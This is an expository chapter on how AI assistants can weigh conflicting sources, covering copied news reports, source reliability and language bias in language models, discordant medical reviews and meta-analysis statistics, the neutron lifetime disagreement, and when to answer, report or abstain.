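*Grading the Narrators* borrows a different approach from medieval Muslim scholars, who judged reports about the prophet Muhammad by the chain of people who had passed them on. Its software raises its confidence in a claim only if a second, independent chain supports it. In eight test cases, it correctly did not raise its confidence, including one where both chains had the same upstream source. But the check compares the recorded origins of each claim, and most web pages have no such record.

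### What models do with copies

Metales and colleagues also tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They showed four models news reports containing 80 false claims and asked whether each claim was true. The claims were about invented people, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | The same three, with a note that they are one source |
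|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, were far more likely to accept a claim after reading it three times, and the note didn't change that significantly. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to have discounted copies in response to the note, but by too much. Three copies should count as much as one report, and it accepted claims with one report 64% of the time. With the note, it rejected every claim, including true ones.

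Removing the copies before the model was given the reports was a more reliable remedy. In a simulated stream of news, giving the models only the earliest report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. It also reduced the share of true claims they accepted, by at most 4.2 points on average. It did not help against reworded copies that the software failed to link, or against sources that had agreed on the same lie without copying each other.

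By contrast, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models strongly discount exact repetitions, but they also give weight to a claimed origin even when nothing confirms it.

The newest large models do the arithmetic accurately when told how the sources depend on one another. Shao and colleagues gave models six short reports from two sources, together with the exact error rates and correlations. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports in their test are worth 1.702 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 weighed them as 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol as 1.702. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three exact copies as about 2.9 reports instead of one. An instruction to count each source only once helped Haiku with copies, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed it anyway. Adding such a rule to every prompt may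 therefore make a good model less accurate.

Outside such experiments, nobody tells an assistant how correlated its sources are. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) comes a little closer to practice, using short stories in which a model has to work out who got their information from whom. It compares two messengers who passed on the same record with two who passed on separate records. This difference changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. But in another part of the benchmark, which also varied how reliable the sources had been in the past, it changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point. The model can evidently tell a shared origin from separate ones, but doesn't always use that information. The stories also state every link in the chain, so they don't test whether an assistant would look for those links itself.

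### Which source a model follows

Early research suggested that models paid little attention to the signs of quality that people look for. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested five models on pairs of web paragraphs with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models adopted a paragraph's answer more often if the paragraph closely matched the question. Adding an opening line that named the question helped, while adding scientific references or making similar changes of style made little difference or even hurt. The study used models like Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are long out of date. It also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models could hardly have judged where a paragraph came from.

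In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) attributed conflicting facts about fictional people and places to fictional sources. Of 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), 11 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. That preference is sensible, but repetition could reverse it. When one social media user's statement appeared twice, the models tended to favor it over a government agency's. When two users supported a statement that appeared only once, the models mostly stayed with the agency. The repeated text seems to have influenced them more than the number of supporters did. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, though usually not enough.

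Metales and colleagues found a different pattern in Llama 3.2, whose answers followed three copies from different outlets but not three from one outlet. The trigger for the effect probably depends on the task. The models Schuster tested had to pick an answer immediately, without reasoning, so a current assistant that reasons first may do better.

A model may also identify the better source but not follow it. Zhang and colleagues described two sources that contradicted each other. One had been correct in seven of eight reports and the other in four. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two records had no effect on which source's report it supported. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better source and always switched to it when the records were swapped. Asking an assistant which source is more reliable is therefore not a good way to find out which one it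 will follow.

The language of a source can affect which of two conflicting claims a model repeats. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) planted two contradictory sentences in collections of real news articles. One sentence might name John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, while the other, in a different language, named John Quellman. The team asked 12 models for the name, using Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. No model gave both names in more than 1% of its answers, whether the collection had 1,000 words or 25,000.

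The prompt encouraged this by asking for only the full name. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 answers (37%) about the short collections. It left out the conflict in the rest, although it had only about 1,000 words to read. The reasoning models ran at their lowest thinking setting, and more thinking might help.

To measure the effect of language, the team swapped the languages of the two sentences and asked again. If a model chose the Chinese sentence both times, for example, that counted as a win for Chinese. Across the models, Russian lost clearly to every other language. Chinese tended to win in the longest collections, and many models favored the language of the question. GPT-5.2 had its own preference: in the longest collections, English won 57% of the comparisons it took part in and Russian 14%. A model that didn't care about language would give each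 at most about 25%. (Östling and Kurfalı estimate that language decides no more than a tenth of cases, but they seem to divide the count for each pair of languages by the total for all ten pairs, so the true share is probably higher.)

The models could find the answer in Russian texts when there was no competing answer, so poor Russian doesn't explain the result. This bias is especially unfortunate for source criticism, because the people closest to an event in Russia will mostly have written about it in Russian.

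## Weighing studies and reviews that disagree

Researchers can combine the results of many scientific studies because the studies measure the same quantity, whereas averaging 1284 and 1312 would not help establish when Elmsted was founded. In a systematic review, researchers look for every study of a question, judge the quality of each, and combine the findings by a method they chose in advance. The statistical combination is called a meta-analysis.

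A good systematic review saves an assistant most of this work, but there is often more than one. By 2019, researchers were publishing about 80 systematic reviews a day. In 2014, Mark Bolland and Andrew Grey counted 24 reviews on whether vitamin D prevents fractures, many of which conflicted. Reviews that address the same question but reach different results are called discordant. In one case, patients lost reimbursement for hyaluronic acid, an arthritis treatment, because of some negative meta-analyses, although other reviews had found a benefit.

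### Two reviews of calcium and vitamin D

In 2016, Connie Weaver and colleagues combined eight trials for the US National Osteoporosis Foundation. People who took calcium and vitamin D together had 30% fewer hip fractures than people who didn't, a relative risk of 0.70. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 0.56 to 0.87. In 2017, Jia-Guo Zhao and colleagues reviewed 33 trials of calcium, vitamin D or both. They found no sign that taking the two together reduced hip fractures. The relative risk was 1.09, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.39.

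The two intervals barely overlap. An assistant would probably recommend the supplements if it found only the first review, but not if it found only the second.

### The Jadad algorithm

In 1997, Alejandro Jadad, Deborah Cook and George Browman published a procedure, usually called the Jadad algorithm, for handling reviews that disagree. The reader answers a few yes/no questions to arrive at either one review or a short list of features to compare.

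| Step | Question or action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Do the reviews address the same question? | Yes: C. No: B |
| B | Choose the review whose question is closest to yours | End |
| C | Do they include the same trials? | Yes: D. No: G |
| D | Are the reviews of equal quality? | Yes: E. No: F |
| E | Compare how the reviewers extracted data, looked for differences between trials and combined the results | End |
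| F | Choose the review of higher quality | End |
| G | Did the reviewers use the same criteria to select trials? | Yes: H. No: I |
| H | Compare the searches and how the reviewers applied their criteria | End |
| I | Compare publication status, the quality of the trials, language restrictions and the use of data on individual patients | End |

The outcome for the two reviews of calcium and vitamin D depends on step A. Zhao's review only included trials among people living in the community, while Weaver's also included people in institutions such as nursing homes. Someone who reads the question strictly will answer "no" at step A and go to step B. Zhao's review is then the better match for a 70-year-old who lives at home. For a nursing home resident, only Weaver's review covers people in institutions, though it mixes them with people who live at home.

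A reader who thinks both teams asked whether the supplements prevent fractures in older people will answer "yes" and go to step C. The reviews include different trials, which leads to step G, and their criteria differ on where participants lived, which leads to step I. There the reader has to compare four features, with no instruction on what to do if each review is better on two of them.

The strict reading is more useful because it points to a possible reason for the conflict. People in nursing homes are often short of vitamin D and break their hips more often, so supplements may help them more. But the two teams also made other choices differently, so the difference in population may not have caused the conflict.

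### Why two teams choose different reviews

In 2022, Carole Lunny and colleagues tested whether the algorithm gives the same result when someone else applies it. They found 21 published papers, 18 of them about bones and joints, that had used it to choose among reviews that disagreed. One team member removed the original choice from each paper, and others then applied the algorithm again. They chose a different review in 13 of the 21 cases (62%).

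The steps are too vague to give a consistent result. In six of the 13 cases, both teams even made their final choice at the same step. At step I, Lunny's team took "publication status" to mean whether a review covered unpublished trials as well as published ones. Five papers used it to mean how recent the review was, and three looked only at published literature. Twelve of the 21 papers picked out parts of the algorithm instead of following the steps in order, and about half added criteria of their own. Two papers skipped step G and used the review with the most trials.

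The design also has a flaw that clearer instructions would not fix. Users compare the quality of the reviews only if the reviews include the same trials, which did not happen in any of the 21 cases, so steps D, E and F never affected the choice. About a third of the reviews that either team chose had a high risk of bias, meaning that weaknesses in the reviewers' methods could have distorted the result. That is still lower than the 58% among all the reviews that Lunny's team assessed.

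The choice of review often made little difference to the conclusion. In 10 of the 13 disagreements, both teams' choices pointed in the same direction, and in the other three the answer was reversed. But two reviews count as agreeing here even if one finds a large benefit and the other a benefit too small to matter. The paper also doesn't estimate how often two reviews picked at random would have agreed, so it is hard to say how much of the agreement is due to the algorithm.

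Researchers still use the algorithm. In *Artificial Intelligence-Aid Colonoscopy Vs. Conventional Colonoscopy for Polyp and Adenoma Detection*, a 2022 paper on seven discordant meta-analyses, two reviewers applied it separately and then compared their answers. Comparing answers catches careless mistakes, but two colleagues may well share an interpretation that another team would not. A language model that follows the same vague steps could also choose differently from one conversation to the next.

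### Four criteria instead

Lunny's team recommends choosing a review by four criteria until something better exists:

- relevance: how closely its question matches the user's
- recency: when the reviewers last searched for trials
- comprehensiveness: how many trials it includes
- risk of bias: how well the reviewers did their work

The original algorithm omits the second and third. The new list is simpler, but nobody seems to have tested whether two teams using it would choose the same review, either, and it doesn't specify which criterion takes priority if they conflict. Relevance should normally come first, because a flawless review of a different population may not answer the question.

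The number of trials in a review can also mislead, though it sounds like the most objective criterion. Zhao's review includes 33 trials to Weaver's eight, but some of the 33 tested calcium alone or vitamin D alone. An assistant should count only the trials that bear on the user's question, which it can't do from an abstract. Zhao's review is still more recent, and more relevant to people who live at home.

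The Jadad algorithm doesn't seem to have a validated successor yet, though Lunny's team planned an automated one called WISEST in 2022. Researchers can judge a single review with tools such as AMSTAR-2 and ROBIS. In *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*, Lunny and colleagues (2025) applied both to the same reviews to see how much the tools overlap. Such tools can help with the fourth criterion, but they don't determine which of two discordant reviews to follow.

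### Measuring how much studies disagree

If an assistant has no suitable review, or needs to understand why reviews differ, it has to look at the individual studies. Even perfect studies will almost never have identical results, because each one observes a limited number of people or events and its result is therefore partly due to chance. Heterogeneity is variation between results beyond what chance would produce.

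*Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) uses two invented sets of four trials to show why an average isn't enough. In the first set, the relative risks lie between 0.71 and 0.76, and the average is 0.73. In the second, the treatment more than halves the risk in two trials (0.44 and 0.45) and raises it in the other two (1.17 and 1.25), but the average is 0.74. A reader who saw only the averages would think the two sets had the same results.

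The standard statistics show this difference. Suppose there are k studies, and study i has the result yᵢ and the standard error sᵢ, a measure of how far chance is likely to have moved the result. Each study gets the weight wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², so more precise studies count for more.

| Statistic | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fixed-effect average, M | Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, with standard error 1/√(Σwᵢ) |
| Q | Σwᵢ(yᵢ − M)² |
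| I² | (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or 0 if this is negative |
| Between-study variance, τ² | (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ), or 0 if this is negative |
| Random-effects average, M* | The same as M, but with weights 1/(sᵢ² + τ²) |
| 95% prediction interval | M* ± t × √(τ² + SE²), where SE is the standard error of M* |

The fixed-effect average assumes that all studies measure one true value and differ only by chance. If that is so, Q should be close to k − 1. A much larger Q means the studies differ more than their sampling errors would explain. I² expresses this excess as the percentage of the variation that chance doesn't explain. It is 0% for the first set of trials and 93% for the second.

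The between-study variance, τ², estimates how much the true values vary between studies. The table gives the oldest common formula, by DerSimonian and Laird, but others can give somewhat different results. The square root of τ², τ, is easier to interpret than I² because it is in the same unit as the results. The random-effects average accounts for this variation, which makes the weights more equal and the standard error larger.

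The prediction interval estimates where the true value would lie in a new, similar study. Its multiplier, t, comes from Student's t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies. The multiplier is 2.45 for eight studies and 12.7 for three, and with two studies the interval is undefined. A confidence interval for the average can be narrow even when the studies differ a lot, so the prediction interval is usually more informative for someone who wants to know what to expect in their own case.

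I², the statistic that papers report most often, is easy to misread because a high value doesn't show that the differences between studies are large enough to matter. Suppose two trials of a painkiller differ by 2 points on a 100-point scale, which hardly any patient would notice. If each trial has a standard error of 2, Q is 0.5 and I² is 0%, but if each has a standard error of 0.5, Q is 8 and I² is 88%.

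### When GRADE lowers its rating for inconsistency

GRADE is the standard scheme for rating how certain a body of medical evidence is. The four ratings are high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts as high, and reviewers lower the rating if they find any of five kinds of problem. One is inconsistency, which Guyatt and colleagues define as variation between results that nobody can explain. Their 2025 guidance relies mainly on looking at the results side by side, in up to three stages:

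1. Do the results differ substantially, with little overlap between the confidence intervals? If not, the rating stays.
2. Do a substantial proportion of the results lie on opposite sides of the threshold that matters? If most lie on one side, the rating stays.
3. Does a credible difference between subgroups explain the conflict? If so, reviewers present each subgroup separately. If not, they lower the rating.

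The threshold in the second stage can be either no effect or the smallest effect that patients would care about. This choice can determine whether reviewers lower the rating, as in a set of 13 trials of local anesthetic injections for pain after knee replacement. On average, the injections reduced pain by 14 mm on a 100 mm scale, and I² was about 95%. Twelve of the 13 trials favored the injections. If the claim is only that the injections reduce pain, the rating stays the same despite the disagreement. But if the claim is that they reduce pain by at least 10 mm, which the example takes as the smallest reduction that matters, eight trials support it and five don't, so reviewers should lower the rating.

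The same approach works for an assistant. It can simply say yes when a user asks whether the injections help at all, but when a user asks whether they are worth the trouble, it should say that the trials disagree about that.

Guyatt and colleagues write that serious inconsistency is rare when I² is below 30% and that the need to consider a lower rating grows as I² rises, but they don't give a cutoff. *Misusing I² for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* lists relying too heavily on I² among the problems that can lead to inappropriate ratings.

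The third stage is the hardest to carry out honestly. Studies differ in so many ways that reviewers can nearly always find a feature that separates the high results from the low ones. Guyatt and colleagues therefore want reviewers to write down a few possible explanations in advance, ideally no more than three, and to predict the direction of each. An explanation is also more credible if a statistical test suggests that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and if the comparison comes from within studies. When a single trial treats both older and younger patients, age is one of the few things that differ between the two groups, but when the two groups are in separate trials, any other difference between the trials could be responsible.

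One example from Guyatt and colleagues concerns beta blockers, which are drugs that slow the heart. In trials among patients with heart failure, each additional heart rate reduction of five beats per minute was associated with an 18% lower risk of death. The researchers had specified this analysis in advance, and its P value was 0.006. But it was one of 12 hypotheses, and all the comparisons were between trials. Guyatt and colleagues rate its credibility as moderate, which is high enough to use it under their rules.

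An assistant usually reads the conflicting results before it thinks of age, dose or country as an explanation, and when it does, it fails the first of these conditions. The difference in population between the Weaver and Zhao reviews is an explanation of this kind, so an assistant should present it as a possible cause of the conflict, not the established one.

### The lifetime of the neutron

The arithmetic of one conflict in physics is easy to follow because it involves only one number, the average lifetime of a neutron outside an atomic nucleus. Such a neutron decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino after a little under 15 minutes on average. Physicists measure this lifetime in two main ways.

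In a trap experiment, they store very slow neutrons in a container or a magnetic field, wait, and count how many remain. The most precise of these, UCNτ at Los Alamos, gave 877.75 seconds in 2021, with an error of about 0.36. (This combines the error due to limited data with the error due to possible flaws in the apparatus, by adding their squares and taking the square root.)

In a beam experiment, neutrons fly through an apparatus while physicists count the decays. Physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collect the protons from these decays in an electric and magnetic trap and periodically release them onto a detector. The lifetime is the number of neutrons in the apparatus divided by the number of decays per second. *Precise Measurements of the Decay of Free Neutrons* (2021) explains that this calculation depends on knowing the absolute numbers of neutrons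 and protons and how efficiently the detectors count them. The 2013 result was 887.7 seconds, with an error of about 2.2 seconds.

The two results are 9.95 seconds apart, or 4.4 times their combined error. If both experiments measured the same lifetime and their error estimates were correct, a gap this large would occur in about one of every 80,000 such pairs.

A fixed-effect meta-analysis would give the trap result a weight of 1/0.36² = 7.7 and the beam result a weight of 1/2.25² = 0.2, so the trap result would count for 97.5% of the average. Q is 19.1, when chance alone would give about 1, so I² is about 95% and τ is about 6.8 seconds. Because τ is much larger than either error, a random-effects meta-analysis would weight the two results almost equally.

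| Method | Lifetime in seconds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trap result alone | 877.75 | 0.36 |
| Beam result alone | 887.7 | 2.2 |
| Fixed-effect average | 878.0 | 0.36 |
| Random-effects average | 882.5 | 5.0 |

Neither average is a good answer. The fixed-effect average makes the beam experiment appear to confirm the trap experiment, since the value has hardly moved and the error is as small as before. The random-effects average has an error that better reflects the disagreement, but neither method measured a lifetime of 882.5. If one of the experiments has an undiscovered flaw, the true value is probably near 878 or near 888, and a value in the middle is less likely. An assistant that gave either average without mentioning the conflict would be resolving it silently.

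Using the latest trap measurement gives much the same result. In *Measurement of the Free Neutron Lifetime in a Magneto-Gravitational Trap*, Musedinovic, Blokland and colleagues (2024) added three more years of UCNτ data and got 877.82 seconds, with an error of about 0.3. Combining this value with the beam result gives a fixed-effect average of 878.0 and, again, a random-effects average of 882.5. The new value includes the data behind the 2021 value, so an assistant that combined all three numbers would count those data twice.

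### How the Particle Data Group treats the beam result

The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration, publishes the standard reference values for particle physics. Its *n MEAN LIFE* listing (n is the neutron) currently gives 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds, an average of eight trap results. In a note at the top, the group explains that this average leaves out the one beam measurement of comparable precision, and that including it would give 878.6 ± 0.6. The beam result appears further down, under a heading for data the group doesn't use. The group also marks which results replace earlier ones from the same data, which prevents double counting.

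The group has changed its mind about this. The Particle Data Group (2017) still included the beam result, which accounted for 11.2 of a total Q of 18.2, and published an average of 880.2 ± 1.0 seconds. The Particle Data Group (2020) left it out, again with a note on what the average would be otherwise. An assistant may therefore find two official averages from the group that differ by almost two seconds, partly because of new data and partly because the group dropped the beam result.

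When results disagree, the group widens the error of its average by a scale factor, roughly the square root of Q/(k − 1). Unlike a random-effects calculation, this does not change the average itself. For the two results above, the scale factor would be 4.4, and the average would become 878.0 ± 1.6. That is a better warning than ± 0.36, but the beam value still falls well outside the range.

The current scale factor is 1.8 for the trap results alone. *Fundamental Neutron Physics* (2023), a US white paper, took an earlier factor of 1.8 as a sign that even the trap experiments had underestimated some of their errors. Applying the formulas to the eight results gives a Q of 23.8 (about 7 would be expected by chance), an I² of 71% and a τ of 1.3 seconds. The random-effects average is 879.3 seconds, a second higher than the group's value, because the very precise UCNτ result gets about 20% of the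 weight instead of 65%.

The eight trap results also give a prediction interval of 875.7 to 882.9 seconds. The beam result of 887.7 seconds lies above it, even when the interval's upper end is raised to 885.9 to allow for the beam experiment's own error. The beam result is therefore surprisingly high, even given how much the trap results disagree with one another.

The group's note names the result it left out and gives the average with that result included, which is close to what an assistant should do when it chooses between conflicting results. But the note doesn't explain why the group left out the beam result, and only refers readers to a paper on the disagreement. A reader who compares the two averages, 878.3 and 878.6, could also easily conclude that the beam experiment found almost the same lifetime, when the difference was about nine seconds. An assistant should give the rejected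 value itself, 887.7, as well as the average that includes it.

### Newer measurements and possible causes

The obvious explanation for the split is a flaw in one of the methods. Trap experiments underestimate the neutron's lifetime if neutrons escape or are lost in the walls. Beam experiments overestimate it if protons go missing, and losing about one in 90 would explain the gap.

*Detection of Molecular Hydrogen in a Proton Trap* (Caylor, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) tested one way this could happen at NIST. A trapped proton can take an electron from a molecule of leftover hydrogen gas, become a neutral atom and escape, leaving behind a charged hydrogen molecule that the detector may not register. The team showed that this occurs when there is enough hydrogen, but concluded that it probably did not affect the published lifetime much. Since several team members also work on the beam method,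 independent confirmation would be useful.

A newer beam experiment at J-PARC, a Japanese accelerator center, avoids the problem by counting electrons instead of protons. Fuwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2024) report a lifetime of 877.2 seconds, with an error of about 4 seconds, in *Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC*. This agrees with the trap results and is 2.3 standard errors below the average of the older beam experiments. "Beams give 888 and traps give 878" was a fair summary until 2024, but now only the beam experiments that count protons disagree with the rest.

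The Japanese team took data under four sets of conditions, and the averages range from 870.9 to 884.8 seconds. Their Q is 15.8, when chance would give about 3, and the team has not found the cause. An assistant that cited only the combined 877.2 would hide this conflict within a single paper. The team also calculated an average of all the beam experiments, 886.0 ± 1.8, which again is a value that neither group of experiments found.

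The Particle Data Group does not list this measurement, even among its unused data, although the cut-off date in the *Summary Tables* (2026) is January 15, 2026. The group may be waiting for journal publication. An assistant that relies only on the official average will miss the most informative new evidence about the conflict.

Another estimate comes from the early universe, because the neutron's lifetime affects how much helium formed in the first minutes after the Big Bang. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) derives a lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds from a new measurement of that helium. This favors the traps over the proton-counting beams by 2.4 standard errors, assuming no unknown physics changed the amount of helium. This estimate is much less precise, but its method has almost nothing in common with the others, so it is unlikely to share their mistakes.

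Both methods may also be right. Trap experiments count every neutron that disappears, while the older beam experiments count only decays that produce a proton. If about 1% of neutrons decayed into something else, the two methods would be measuring different things and their results would not conflict. Silagadze (2026), in *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays*, reviews several such proposals, including decay into dark matter or into a hydrogen atom. Some of them conflict with other experiments, and decay into hydrogen is far too rare to explain the difference. The best theoretical prediction also fits the trap value. Silagadze regards the puzzle as open, and *Fundamental Nuclear and Particle Physics At Neutron Sources* (2025) also leaves open whether the cause is experimental error or new physics.

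The evidence since 2013 mostly favors a neutron lifetime of about 878 seconds. But no one has found what is wrong with the NIST result, and an assistant should not invent a reason. It can say that experiments counting protons from a beam give a longer lifetime and that the cause of the difference is unknown.

### When to pool, pick or report the split

An assistant should treat disagreeing reviews differently from disagreeing studies. Averaging reviews is almost always a mistake, because reviews of the same question tend to include many of the same trials, and the average would count those trials more than once. The assistant should pick the review that best fits the user's question, using the other three criteria to decide between reviews that fit about equally well. It should name the review and explain the choice, for example by saying that the review covers people who live at home. If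 another good review reaches the opposite conclusion, the assistant should mention that one too.

For individual studies, the right response depends on the pattern of the results:

| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| The results differ by no more than chance would explain | Pool them |
| They differ by more, but all support the same answer to the user's question | Pool them, and give the range if the size of the effect matters |
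| They are scattered, and the differences matter to the user | Give the range or prediction interval, and say that the studies disagree |
| They fall into separate groups | Report each group's result, with the likely cause if there is one |

Pooling also requires that the studies measured the same quantity and had no data in common. Even then, an assistant should use a published average if it can find a good one. Search results contain the studies that a search engine ranked highly, and systematic reviews are designed to avoid relying on such a selection. If the assistant calculates an average itself, it should list the studies it included.

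Two or three results are often too few to show whether the values are scattered or fall into separate groups. The neutron results look like groups because physicists have repeated both methods, and each has given similar values several times. With only one trap result and one beam result, an assistant could still report that the two methods gave different values, but it would have little reason to attribute the difference to the methods rather than the individual experiments.

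As with Elmsted's founding year, the user's purpose matters. A school student only needs to know that the lifetime is a little under 15 minutes, but for a cosmologist, the gap changes the predicted amount of helium in the early universe by about 0.8%, more than the error of about 0.5% in the latest measurement. The cosmologist needs to know both values and that the official average leaves one out.

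## Deciding whether to adjudicate, report or decline

An assistant seldom knows for certain which source is right, even after tracing the sources and weighing the evidence. For Elmsted, it might give 1284 a 65% probability and 1312 a 35% probability, since the founding charter would settle the matter if the town council copied it honestly in 1390. Whether 65% is enough to answer "1284" depends on how much harm a mistake would do and what the user could do with both years.

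### A threshold of 50%

Pham and Tran derive a simple rule from their scoring of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average. This is more than an abstention earns if p is above 50%. The assistant should therefore give its most likely answer if that answer is more likely right than wrong, and otherwise abstain. (C. K. Chow published the general form of this rule in 1970.)

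If "1284" has a 65% chance of being correct, giving that answer earns 0.3 points on average. If a third register gave 1298, and the probabilities were 40%, 35% and 25%, the assistant should abstain, even though 1284 might still be the most likely year. Applying the rule therefore requires a probability for each answer, not just a ranking.

### Why a fixed preference fails somewhere

Most existing methods skip this estimate. Their designers decide in advance whether a model should follow the retrieved document or its own memory when the two conflict.

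Suppose a model gains one point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer, and can answer 60% of questions correctly from memory. If it always trusts its memory, it scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per question, whatever documents it receives. If it always trusts the document, it scores 0.8 when 90% of documents are right and −0.4 when 30% are. Trusting the document is better only when more than 60% of documents are right.

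The general proof works the same way. Any fixed rule has one average score on questions where the document is right and another on questions where it is wrong. If only the share of right documents changes, these two averages stay the same, so the rule's overall score moves along a straight line between them. Someone who knows the share can pick the rule with the highest line at that point. Joining the highest points gives a curve that bends upward, and no single line rises above it. A rule that is best at one share but not at another therefore falls below the curve at the second, where a different rule scores higher.

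Pham and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE to test this. As reported earlier, methods that follow the supplied facts scored well on it when the facts were right and very badly when they were false. Each question comes with a small set of facts from Wikidata, a public database, in four versions. One version has the right facts, one lacks a fact that the answer depends on, one replaces the true answer with a false one, and one includes both answers. Pham and Tran ran thirteen methods on all four versions of 675 questions, each with one or both of two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

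The table combines Qwen's published scores to show points per 100 questions at different shares of correct supplied facts. USC has the model answer several times and keeps the most consistent answer. Astute RAG starts from the model's own knowledge, and GenRead ignores the supplied facts.

| Share of right facts | USC | Astute RAG | GenRead | Pham and Tran's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −44 | −4 | −1 | 24 |
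| 25% | −25 | 4 | −1 | 30 |
| 50% | 7 | 16 | 0 | 37 |
| 75% | 39 | 28 | 1 | 51 |
| 90% | 59 | 35 | 1 | 62 |

The best existing method changes from GenRead to Astute RAG to USC as the facts become more reliable. Pham and Tran's system leads in every row, though its lead at 90% is small enough to be chance. But they gave their system the share of facts that were right, which the other methods have no setting for. In practice, an assistant isn't given the reliability of its documents, so a developer would have to estimate it by checking a sample of past answers, preferably separately for each kind of source.

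### Why the size of a disagreement does not help

An alternative is to decide based on the size of the disagreement. The AdaCAD method compares the model's predictions for the next word with and without the document. The more the predictions differ, the more weight it gives the document, on the assumption that the document contains information the model lacks.

A large difference can just as well mean that the document is wrong. The 28-year difference between Elmsted's two registers would be the same whichever one was mistaken. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases doesn't change the odds, and Pham and Tran prove that a rule using such evidence cannot beat the best rule that ignores it.

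They also checked whether AdaCAD's measure is this uninformative. On questions with false facts, the difference between Llama's predictions averaged 0.345 when its own answer was right and 0.343 when it was wrong. On the 267 of these questions that Llama could answer from memory, it answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD. With an ordinary prompt, it was wrong only 20% of the time because it mostly abstained.

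If the county register gave 3112 as the founding year, an assistant could safely reject that date because it knows the year 3112 hasn't happened yet, not because of the size of the gap.

### What Pham and Tran's system does

Their system estimates the missing probabilities in four steps:

1. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the question, six times over. A fact that appears in all six sets is more likely to be knowledge than a guess.
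2. A small neural network estimates how likely each note is to be true, and attaches a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I believe".
3. The model reads the question, the supplied facts and the notes, and writes down separately what the facts support and what it knows itself.
4. A second small program estimates the probability of each candidate answer, adjusts it for the reliability of the documents, and gives the best answer if its probability is above 50%.

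The adjustment multiplies the odds that any answer from a document is right. If the program was trained where 25% of the documents were right and now works where 75% are, those odds rise by a factor of nine, so a probability of 50% becomes 90%.

Writing the notes matters because models tend to repeat what they have just read. When Qwen received false facts on questions it could answer from memory, it got only 8.2% of them right, even though its prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. With the notes, it got 67.0% right.

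Across all four versions of the questions, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for USC, the best existing method. The entire gain comes from the version in which a false answer replaces the true one, where the system scored 17.9 and USC scored −56.9. In the other three versions, USC scored 2 to 7 points higher. The system therefore gives up a little accuracy to protect against false documents, which is worthwhile if they are common.

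GRACE probably makes those documents easier to catch than they would be in practice. The planted answer was George Washington in 101 of the 675 sets of false facts, one of which lists him as a child of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. Excluding these sets hardly changed the result, but the other errors are also artificial, and a plausible mistake in a respected register would be harder to spot.

The gain also disappears when the model lacks knowledge of the subject. On 1,000 yes/no questions about housing law, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. The theory predicts this, since a model with no knowledge of the subject has nothing to check a document against.

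### Adding the option to report

Pham and Tran's scoring has no place for a report, which can be useful to someone even though it doesn't settle the question. The extension that follows is not from their paper, and its numbers are only illustrations. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c, a report is worth r, and declining is worth 0. Answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than r, the value of a report, if

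p > (r + c) / (1 + c)

With c = 1 and r = 0, the threshold is 50% again. The table gives it for other values.

| Value of a report (r) | Low stakes (c = 0.25) | Medium stakes (c = 1) | High stakes (c = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 55% | 91% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 70% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 90% | 98% |

Suppose a report on Elmsted is worth 0.4. Someone writing a pub quiz loses little if the year is wrong, so 65% confidence is enough to answer "1284". A town council that might put the wrong year on a monument should get a report instead, because answering "1284" would require 94% confidence.

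The value of a report depends mostly on the user's expertise. Suppose the user will read the report, choose an answer and act on it, and that the time this takes subtracts 0.1 from the report's value. With c = 1, a report is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 to a medieval historian who would choose correctly 90% of the time, and the threshold rises to 85%. It is worth nothing to a user who would choose correctly only 55% of the time, and the threshold falls to 50%. In both cases, the assistant should answer unless its chance of being right is more than five percentage points below the user's, because an answer saves the user time.

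This simple version undervalues reports when the stakes are high, because it assumes that the user must choose one of the answers. The town council could instead leave the year off the monument or pay someone to examine the charter. A report that allows such precautions can be very useful, even to a user who can't tell which source is right.

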